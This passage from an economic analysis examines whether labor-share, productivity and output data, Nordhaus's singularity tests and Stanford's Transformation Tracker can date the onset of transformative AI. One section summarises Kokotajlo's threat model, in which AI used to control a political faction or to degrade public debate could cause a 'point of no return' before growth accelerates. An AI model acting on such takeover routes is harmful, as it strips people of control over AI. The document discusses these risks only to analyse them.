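The last term is zero before *T*. The old trend is *b*, and *c* is the change in the yearly decline. If *c* is clearly negative, the decline has accelerated. When the old trend and the date are known, the standard error of *c* after *n* years is

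*σ* ÷ √(1² + 2² + … + *n*²)

where *σ* is the normal scatter of yearly figures around the trend. With a scatter of 0.7 points, for example, an extra fall of 0.3 points a year would take four years to reach two standard errors. Real labor shares tend to stay above or below trend for several years at a time, so the true wait would be longer. An analyst who searched for *T* would also need a higher critical value.

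### From automation to the labor share

How fast the labor share might fall depends on what AI does with the work it takes over. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, modeled this for 2030. Their approximate equation for the change in the logarithm of the labor share is

−(1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* + (1 − *σ*)*ψmda* − (1 − *σ*) × (2/3) × Δln *r*

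Here *m* is the share of tasks that AI affects and *d* is how often people use it for those tasks, so *md* is the share of the economy's work done with AI. AI does a fraction *ψ* of that work without a worker. For each task it automates, *ρ* new tasks appear for people. *a* is the cost saving, *r* is the cost of renting capital, and *σ*, set at 0.5, now measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

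The first term is the pay that moves from workers to the owners of machines. The second shifts income back toward workers, because as automated tasks become cheap, the tasks that still need people take up more of total spending. The third reflects the scarcity of capital. If firms cannot build data centers fast enough, owners of existing ones can charge more.

In the middle scenario, the three terms are −0.068, +0.020 and −0.015. They sum to about −0.062, which lowers a labor share of 60% to 56.4%. The exact solution is 56.1%.

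| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The official labor share can be compared with the substantial scenario only by how much each changes, because the two start from different levels. Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional 60% for the whole economy, while the official series covers nonfarm businesses and starts lower. The official figure of 52.7% is already below the labor share in the scenario, but that does not mean the scenario has come true.

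The labor share can also fall without workers earning less. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, but output is 32% higher, so almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. The share can fall a good deal without much growth, too, because automating a task moves its entire wage bill to capital even if the machine is only 1% cheaper than the worker. The labor share is therefore a better indicator of automation than of how much AI has transformed the economy.

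The labor share also depends heavily on the supply of capital. With the same AI in the extreme scenario, the share in 2030 is 41% if capital expands very slowly and 49% if firms can get as much as they want at the usual cost.

The declines in the three scenarios are uneven, but if they were spread evenly over four years, the labor share would fall by about 0.15 points a year in the modest scenario, 1 in the substantial one and 3.7 in the extreme one. With a scatter of 0.7 points, the trend test would then need about six years to detect the modest decline, two for the substantial one and one for the extreme one. The scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and nearly all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the small effects so far fit either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one.

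## Productivity and output as evidence

The industrial revolution raised living standards because people produced far more per hour. Output and productivity are therefore the most direct economic signs of a comparable change. American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but far more slowly than any proposed threshold for transformative AI requires. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the improvement.

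### How fast growth would have to be

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That threshold is ten times the average rate since 1900, which was about 3% a year according to Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out rebounds. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 the next year, growth would be 36%, but output would still be below its earlier peak.

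The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion based on doubling times. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives the wording. AI has a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling times and growth rates are interchangeable:

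doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| Benchmark | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy since 1900 | 3% | 23 years |
| Christiano's eight-year doubling | 9% | 8 years |
| 10% threshold | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Christiano's criterion measures how abrupt a transition is, not when it began. AI Impacts checked it against estimates of world output and found only two periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. These were 4000 to 3000 BC and, less certainly, 10,000 to 4000 BC. The industrial revolution was therefore a slow takeoff under this criterion.

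A slow takeoff could still feel sudden. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, total output grows as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
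| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output grew even 1% a year, so this counts as slow. But growth passes 10%, 30% and 100% within three years, so the choice of threshold hardly affects the date in an explosion like this one.

The choice matters much more if growth rises only a little, as most economists expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI could match highly competent chief executives and robots could do every task in an autonomous factory. Their median forecast for that scenario was American growth of 3.5% a year. This would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would, but it would not cross any threshold in the first table. A simulation by the research organization RAND found that AI able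 to replace workers completely would add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, compared with AI that only assists them. If growth were otherwise 2%, the total would still be below 10%. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of them. If the economists are right, extremely capable AI could spread through the economy without pushing growth past any of these thresholds.

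Lowering the threshold would cause false alarms instead. Since 2001, annual American GDP growth has exceeded 3.5% only twice, in 2004 and 2021. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* attributes the first to the start of the housing bubble and the second to the recovery from the pandemic.

### American productivity since 2019

Labor productivity in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.3% a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the weak 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' test for transformative AI requires growth of at least three times the historical average. That would be 6.6% a year using the average since 1947, or 4.5% using the previous cycle.

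The improvement is also too small to rule out chance. The previous cycle contains 48 quarters and the current one 27. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, the Chow test for a break at a known date gives a *W* of about 1.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 2 points, *W* would be 2.8, still below that threshold.

Other comparisons make the improvement look larger. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, compares the 2010s with the period since the third quarter of 2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses similar periods. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compares 2025 alone with the decade before, according to *One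 of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026).

| Comparison | Earlier growth | Recent growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1947, and since late 2019 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| 2007–2019, and since late 2019 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| CSIS: 2013–2019, and since 2022 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.8 |
| Brynjolfsson: past decade, and 2025 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.9 |
| Çakır Melek and Miller: 2010s, and mid-2022 to mid-2025 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.1 |

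None of the ratios reaches three. The starting date has a large effect because productivity was erratic during the pandemic. In *Q1 2026*, an analysis for the Productivity Institute, Fleming (2026) measures growth up to the first quarter of 2026 from two dates. It was 2.1% a year from late 2019 but only 1.4% from early 2021. These figures imply that output per hour jumped about 6% in the first five quarters of the pandemic, so early 2021 is an unusually high starting point. Some of that gain had gone by mid-2022, so measuring from then makes growth look stronger.

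Growth also has not clearly accelerated during 2026. Fleming gives year-over-year growth of 2.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it was 2.4%.

### How a revision can change the answer

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that US productivity grew at an annualized 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. On December 8 it raised the figure to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. The estimate of hours worked barely changed. Most of the revision came from output, after the government raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*.

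Annualizing makes both the growth and the revision look larger. An annualized rate of 4.9% means output per hour rose 1.2% in three months, and 3.6% means it rose 0.9%. The revision changed the level of productivity by only 0.3%. The estimate of growth over the full year also rose 0.3 percentage points, from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

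Small revisions like this can still change the result of a simple rule. Suppose someone had agreed to announce that transformative AI had arrived when quarterly productivity growth passed 4.5%, three times the rate of the previous cycle. The first estimate would not have triggered an announcement, but the revised one would have, and a later revision could put growth back below the threshold.

Methods that accumulate evidence are less affected by a revision to a single quarter. On a CUSUM chart designed to detect a one-point rise from 1.5%, the first estimate adds 1.6 points to the running total and the revised one adds 2.9. The difference is large for one quarter, but the chart signals a break only at about 26 points. In the earlier regime-switching example, the first estimate would raise the probability of high growth from 20% to 25%, and the revised one would raise it to 29%.

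Revisions also affect how widespread growth appears to be. The first estimate showed manufacturing productivity rising 0.3% in the quarter, but the revised estimate shows it falling 0.5%. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 8.9% in the same quarter. Over the full year, it rose 5.0% there and fell 0.1% in manufacturing. Anyone who announces an onset date should therefore state which series and data vintage it is based on.

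### The San Francisco Fed's probabilities

Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster asked whether the economy had entered a period of high growth in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), published in May. They ran a regime-switching model on labor productivity and then on total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. For the fourth quarter of 2025 the results were:

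| Measure | Probability of the high-growth regime |
|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 57% |
| TFP | 21% |

Abdelrahman and Foerster conclude that neither labor productivity nor total factor productivity (TFP) shows that a high-growth period has begun. They attribute the gap between the two mainly to capital deepening, since more equipment and software per hour of work raises labor productivity but not TFP. The two measures moved together after the pandemic and separated as AI investment surged, which suggests that workers have better tools but that the economy has not become more efficient overall.

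Labor productivity also began to pull away from TFP around mid-1996, and a long period of high growth followed. With today's data, the model puts both measures in the high-growth regime from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s. But it estimates each quarter from the whole sample, so its estimate for 1995 takes account of the strong growth of 1999.

To remove hindsight, Abdelrahman and Foerster reran the model with data ending in 1997. The probabilities of a high-growth period rose during 1996 and 1997, more for labor productivity than for TFP, but neither established that one had begun. Even this test is too favorable, because it uses figures that have since been revised, while economists at the time had only preliminary ones.

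Abdelrahman and Foerster see a reason for "cautious optimism" in the resemblance. But a single precedent shows only that an uncertain reading is compatible with the start of a boom, and we would also need to know how often no boom follows such a reading. The 57% also comes from the very end of the sample, so there is no later data to correct it. The result for early 2006 from Kahn and Rich's similar model reversed within three years. In both models, even a probability of 100% would indicate only a return to the strong growth of an earlier period.

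### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson was more confident, arguing in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the AI take-off was finally visible. New figures had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace. If fewer workers had produced the same output, productivity must have risen faster, and he estimated that it grew 2.7% that year. According to Ma, he also cautioned that confirming a long-term trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

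His explanation is the productivity J-curve. A general-purpose technology pays off only after firms have reorganized their work, and national accounts do not count most of that effort as investment. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100 of goods an hour, and it takes ten of them off production to redesign its processes. Measured output per hour worked falls to $90, even though the ten are building something valuable. When they return to production, the new processes let everyone produce $105. Measured productivity has risen 17% from its low point, but the lasting gain is only 5%. The dip and recovery look like a J when plotted over time.

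Brynjolfsson believes that the United States is moving from the investment phase into the "harvest phase", when firms get extra output from reorganization that the accounts never recorded as capital. Measured TFP should rise quickly in that phase. But according to CSIS, the San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5%, which looks more like the investment phase. The J-curve is consistent with both weak and strong productivity growth, so it cannot date a transition unless someone also measures the unrecorded investment.

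Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in the same month that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that a J-curve might or might not explain its absence. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics looked only at information and communication technology, where output had risen while employment fell. He took this as a sign that AI was contributing a good deal.

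The amount of AI in use sets a rough limit on its contribution. Korinek and colleagues' estimates imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. If AI had done all that work with no human time, output per hour would be about 1.4% higher in total. CSIS's figures show productivity growing 1.1 percentage points a year faster than before the pandemic, which adds up to more than 4% over four years. This calculation leaves out the effect of building data centers and work that nobody would have done without AI. Even so, AI use can hardly explain most of the improvement.

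### Evidence from industries

If AI is driving productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Çakır Melek and Miller tested this by combining industry productivity data with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. They found that an industry with 10 percentage points more AI adoption tended to have productivity growth about 2 points a year faster. Adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries. They note that causation could run either way, since firms in fast-growing industries may find it easier to adopt AI.

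The paper then examines which industries were responsible for the national improvement. An industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth, so one that produces 5% of output and grows 4% contributes 0.2 percentage points. AI adoption explained less than 3% of the change in these contributions since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturers report less use of AI.

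The gains were also concentrated. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and found that the bottom industries, which together made up about 64% of the economy, contributed nothing on balance. Harberger called this kind of concentrated growth "mushrooms" and called broad growth, like that of American manufacturing in the 1920s, "yeast". Çakır Melek and Miller point out that concentrated gains can be normal early in the spread of a technology, when only the first adopters benefit.

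Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at CSIS, found even less sign of AI in productivity data. He tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024. This can be consistent with the Kansas City result because Luck tested for acceleration, whereas Çakır Melek and Miller's clearest link was with the growth rate itself. Both results would follow if AI has mostly spread through industries where productivity was already growing quickly. The information sector, for example, uses a lot of AI and was a leading contributor to productivity growth before the pandemic. Luck's industry data end in 2024, however, so they cannot rule out later effects.

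### Falling hours and hoarded labor

Luck attributes the improvement to the labor market. Compared with 2013–2019, labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025, while output growth barely changed. Firms had kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly, then gradually let the excess go. If a firm needs 100 workers but employs 104, output per worker rises 4% as the extra four leave and then stops rising.

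The industry data support this account. Growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. The relationship remained strong when Luck controlled for each of the six measures of AI exposure.

Luck also reports that growth in capital slowed, which can be consistent with the San Francisco Fed's emphasis on capital deepening because deepening depends on capital *per hour*. If capital growth slows from 3% to 2.5% while growth in hours slows from 1.5% to 0.2%, growth in capital per hour rises from 1.5% to 2.3%. The faster capital deepening would then be caused by weak growth in hours rather than a national surge of investment.

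Luck also thinks recent productivity growth looks more like the growth after the 2009 recession than that of the late 1990s. After the recession, productivity rose because hours fell faster than output. From 1995 to 2000, it rose because firms produced more, with output growing about 5% a year compared with a norm of 3%. Recent growth does not match the early years of the personal computer either, since hours were still rising between 1987 and 1995.

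The latest figures are less well explained by firms releasing surplus workers from 2021. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annualized 4.9% while hours stayed the same, so firms were not simply producing the same amount with fewer people. Over the full year, though, output grew only 2.6%, far below the pace of the late 1990s, and hours rose 0.2%. If that explanation is right, the gains will also run out, because firms can release surplus workers only once. If productivity keeps growing at 2.4% for another two or three years, the explanation will become a poor one.

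Some of the missing hours may have been worked but not counted. Fleming notes that many businesses include unauthorized immigrants in their payroll reports but leave them out of the state unemployment insurance records that statisticians later use to correct employment totals. Missing a constant share of hours would not affect measured productivity growth. But if that share rose from 2% to 3% in a year, measured growth that year would be about one percentage point too high, which is as large as the whole improvement that economists are trying to explain.

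The dispute already affects public budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began assuming in its forecasts that AI will measurably raise output per worker. Luck estimates that if the recent improvement proves temporary, the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

### Whether output would move in time

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that output is the wrong thing to watch even if statisticians measure it perfectly. Kokotajlo is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but possibly from different advances and after different delays:

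date of faster growth = date AI can raise growth + time to deploy it

point of no return = date AI can cause it + time for it to take effect

The two dates would coincide only if both the abilities and the delays happened to match. Kokotajlo thinks that the point of no return could easily come first, and gives several reasons:

- **Cost.** Automating the economy requires AI that is cheaper than workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction.
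- **Speed.** Designing products and building factories takes years, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- **Secrecy.** Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves, so it would add little to output.
- **Persuasion.** AI could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on how to manage it.

To illustrate the cost argument, suppose an AI system costs $10,000 for an hour of human-level thought and competes with workers who earn $50 an hour. Its price has to fall 200-fold before firms replace the workers. Even if it fell sixfold every year, that would take about three years, during which a government or company could use the system for purposes that matter more than profit.

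Kokotajlo also appeals to history, arguing that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. However, world figures can hide changes in the countries that matter. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England began to grow around 1600, after the conquest of Mexico but before much of the later expansion. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported part of his argument less than he had thought.

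Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* objects more directly, predicting that AI will disrupt ordinary work long before it can transform science. Research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988, so companies can earn more by automating other work. Research is also hard to automate completely. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6. By the time AI could do the rest, it could also do most other jobs, and the effects would be obvious.

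The evidence so far does not fit Epoch AI's prediction well. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. AI was then doing perhaps 1.4% of the work in the wider economy. AI has also solved famous mathematical problems with no visible effect on output. The prediction concerns *full* automation of research, which nobody has achieved, so it could still prove correct. But partial automation has clearly gone much further inside an AI company than outside, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument.

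Kokotajlo does not claim certainty, and accepts that growth could accelerate before the point of no return or at the same time. The argument also concerns the date of that point, which is different from the onset of transformative AI. Output data might date the onset accurately in retrospect, but too late to serve as a warning.

Output figures could also fail to show a transformation that had already reached daily life. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that regulation will keep even very strong AI from changing housing or medicine. Suppose AI makes half the economy grow 20% a year while the other half grows 2%. Total growth is 11% at first. But as products from the fast-growing half become cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their money on them. If that share falls to a fifth, total growth is only 5.6%, even though AI is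 still improving those industries just as quickly.

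## Dashboards that combine many indicators

Researchers who report a single indicator can change their conclusion by picking a different one. Dashboards limit this problem because their builders grade a set of indicators by published rules. The economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests in 2015, hoping to keep a "running scoreboard" of whether growth was accelerating. In 2026 a Stanford University lab built a tracker with 12 indicators, starting from three of those tests.

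### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) uses "singularity" for the idea that improvements in computing and AI could cross some boundary after which economic growth rises rapidly. In his tests, it means the point at which the economy grows 20% a year.

The cost of computing fell about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but this need not speed up the whole economy. People need food as well as information, and making most things also takes labor, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the effect depends on how easily information can replace these other things.

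He first considers whether consumers are spending a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest. If they were, the fastest-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and total growth would rise. American data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929 show a slight tendency in the other direction, which slows growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift toward these products could not cause a singularity, because total growth would never exceed that of the fastest-improving industry.

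Substitution in production could have a much larger effect. In the model, output depends on two inputs:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *K*, *L*)

*K* is the quantity of information capital, *A* is its productivity and *L* is labor, which here includes every other input. *A* × *K* is "effective" capital. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms use about *σ*% more capital per unit of labor.

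- If *σ* is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their money on capital as it gets cheaper. Labor becomes the bottleneck, and growth in output per person falls toward zero.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, capital's share stays the same and growth settles at a constant rate.
- If *σ* is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100% and growth accelerates without limit.

In the last case, output eventually becomes proportional to *A* × *K*. A fixed fraction of output goes into new capital, and each new unit produces more than the one before. The growth rate therefore keeps rising even if *A* improves at a constant pace.

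Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labor, a *σ* of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing 200% a year, even though workers' share of income had fallen almost to zero. In this model, a falling labor share and rapidly rising wages are signs of the same transition.

### What the six tests showed

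Nordhaus then checked whether American data looked like the early part of such a path. Most of the data ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *σ* is above 1 | *σ* is near 1, and estimates cannot tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
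| Capital's share of income is rising | It rose almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | It was growing, although computer equipment's share had recently fallen | Positive |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Industries outside information technology showed no broad acceleration | Negative |

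The last test is indirect. If computers and software were improving much faster than statisticians realized, the industries that use them would seem to get more output from the same inputs. Their measured total factor productivity would rise quickly, and it did not.

For the two positive results, Nordhaus extended the trends to estimate when growth might reach 20%. In the simulation, that happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant enough for 20% growth.

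Eleven years of AI progress have hardly changed the first of these dates. Labor's latest share is 52.7%, so capital's is 47.3%. If capital's share rose by the same 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096.

### Whether past data can warn of a threshold

According to the introduction to the published 2021 version, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), the conclusion is tentative but the tests "can give early warning signs". A commenter in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, an online discussion named after the paper, disagrees, arguing that a singularity in which intelligence improves itself after crossing a threshold is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

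Within the model, the warning signs are real, because capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off. But this assumes that *σ* stays the same, and Nordhaus himself sees no reason why it should. If *σ* is constant, capital's share, *α*, follows

*α* ÷ (1 − *α*) = constant × (*A* × *K* ÷ *L*)^(1 − 1/*σ*)

For the share to rise from 40% to 80%, the left side has to increase sixfold. The amount of effective capital this requires depends heavily on *σ*.

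| *σ* | Increase in effective capital per worker | Years, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No increase is enough | Never |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 94 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 56 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 38 |

Suppose *σ* has always been 1 and then jumps to 2 because AI learns to do work that only people could do before. Until the jump, capital's share would be flat no matter how fast computers improved. An economist running the tests the day before would find no sign of a singularity, even though it was less than four decades away. The projection to 2100 therefore depends on the assumption that machines will replace people no more easily in the future than in the past, and AI might change that.

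Even with *σ* fixed, the straight-line projection probably gives too late a date. Under the formula with a *σ* of 1.25, capital's share rises about 0.5 points a year when the share is 40% and effective capital grows 10% a year. When the share is 80% and output grows 20% a year, the share rises 0.8 points a year.

A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* thought the tests made a singularity soon less likely, and would have put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% on economic arguments alone. But the commenter also objected that the tests use little recent data and a model that makes strong assumptions about what technological change looks like. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* acknowledges that other models are possible but challenges readers to find a concrete one that fits the data better.

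The threshold objection is convincing against using the tests to forecast a date a century away. It is much weaker if someone repeats the tests regularly, because the tests could show that the economy had crossed a threshold even if they gave no warning.

### Stanford's 12 indicators

The tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is meant for repeated use. The lab launched it in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab also changed its description from "explosive economic growth driven by AI" to a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The indicators and grading rules stayed the same, so the tracker still tests specifically for explosive growth.

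The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It dropped the other three for these reasons:

- **Substitution between capital and labor.** Timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.
- **Capital relative to output.** Theory does not clearly predict whether the ratio should rise or fall.
- **Productivity growth that official statistics miss.** Nobody publishes regular estimates, though the lab hopes to add some from another of its projects.

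These are sensible practical reasons, but the first means leaving out the number that decides whether Nordhaus's model produces a singularity at all.

The lab then added output growth, interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted private capital share. This last measure is the share of the money spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, both at the manufacturer and at all of its direct and indirect suppliers. Suppose a phone costs $100. The manufacturer pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its capital and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker pays $35 in wages and keeps $15. Owners receive $45 in total and workers receive $55, so the capital share is 45%. A share of 100% would mean that machines made the phone, its parts and everything needed to produce them, with no human labor.

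The grades of July 1, 2026 were:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share in electronics | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector | Neutral |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
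| Real 10-year interest rate | Mild |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |

In May the count was seven neutral, three mild and two strong, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's first research note. The only difference is the interest rate, which the lab had graded neutral in the tracker's first version. Both versions give the same written assessment, that rates are elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so the rate probably moved only slightly past a cutoff.

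The Stanford Digital Economy Lab promised monthly updates, but no grades newer than July's appear to be public. The July grades predate the strong productivity figures and record-low labor share of the third quarter. When the lab reissued its research note under the new name on August 10, it kept the May count. A working paper explaining the method in full does not seem to be out yet.

### How the tracker grades an indicator

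The lab compares each indicator with what would have been normal before the pandemic. It first converts shares to log-odds so that, like growth rates, they have no upper or lower limit. It then fits a straight line to data from the start of the series, typically 1997, to 2019:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *u*ₜ

Here *b* is the trend and *u*ₜ is the distance from the line. In the model, each distance can depend on earlier ones, so that an ordinary run of good years does not look extraordinary.

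The lab then runs a bootstrap. It uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history, fits a new line to that history and simulates the years after 2019 from the new line. Repeating this many times produces a range of values that would be unsurprising if nothing had changed. The range is wider than it would be if the lab treated its original trend line as exactly right.

Finally, the lab compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated averages.

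| Position among the simulated values | Grade |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile or below | Contradictory |
| Between the 20th and 80th percentiles | Neutral |
| 80th percentile up to the 95th | Mild |
| 95th percentile or above | Strong |

Averaging over a year makes the grades less sensitive to one unusual quarter, but it also delays them. If output growth jumped from 2% to 6%, the average would reach only 3% after one quarter.

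The grades also have a ceiling. If annual output growth averages 2.3% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top grade, "strong", begins at about 4.8%, so growth of 5% and growth of 30% would receive the same grade. Capital's share already has the top grade, which would not change even if the labor share fell to 45%, as in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues. The tracker can show that an indicator is unusual, but readers need the underlying numbers to judge whether the change is anywhere near as large as those of the industrial revolution.

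### What the 2010 baseline rewards

The lab's most questionable choice is to center the simulated values on the fitted line's value in 2010, which assumes that the trend was flat from then on. An indicator that has simply kept rising will therefore look more and more unusual.

Two imaginary series both have a fitted value of 40% in 2010 and normally stay within about one percentage point of their trend. The first rises 0.2 points a year throughout. The second falls 0.2 points a year until 2019, then climbs back to 40% by 2026.

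| Series | Level in 2026 | Grade against the 2010 level | Grade against the continued trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 43.2% | Strong | Neutral |
| Falls, then recovers | 40.0% | Neutral | Strong |

The tracker gives its highest grade to the series in which nothing changed, but no grade to the series with an obvious break. The first series would already have passed the cutoff for "strong" in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

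The lab chose this baseline deliberately, so that an indicator that had been falling must return to a higher level before it counts as evidence, and so that the persistence of a trend counts as evidence in itself. A good argument for this is that if the transition to an economy run by machines takes many decades, a test that treats the existing trend as normal could miss it entirely, because the transition would be part of the trend. But persistence cannot date the onset, because it shows only how far an indicator has moved since 2010, not when its behavior changed.

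The two indicators with strong grades, capital's share and the share of software and R&D, resemble the first imaginary series. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both as continuing their historical upward trends "without signs of abatement". Those trends began before generative AI, so neither grade is evidence that AI has begun to transform the economy.

Information equipment is more interesting because its trend reversed, although it is graded only mild. Its share of business equipment fell from 2000 until 2015 and has since recovered to the level of the early 2000s. However, the reversal began seven years before ChatGPT was released.

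### How surprising six elevated indicators are

Half of the 12 indicators are at or above the 80th percentile. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20% chance of being there, so two or three would be typical. If the indicators were also independent, the chance of *k* elevated indicators would be

[12! ÷ (*k*! × (12 − *k*)!)] × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(12 − *k*)

Summing the probabilities gives 1.9% for six or more and 7.3% for five or more. May's count was five, so the small move in interest rates was enough to make the total appear significant at the usual 5% level.

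The 1.9% is too low because the indicators are not independent, and when indicators move together, many of them can be high by chance. Labor productivity usually rises when output does, and software appears in two of the indicators. Building data centers could raise the shares of both information equipment and software while also increasing electricity generation, so a single cause could account for up to four of the six elevated indicators.

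| How the 12 indicators move | Chance that six or more are elevated |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2% |
| In six identical pairs | 10% |
| In four identical groups of three | 18% |
| All together | 20% |

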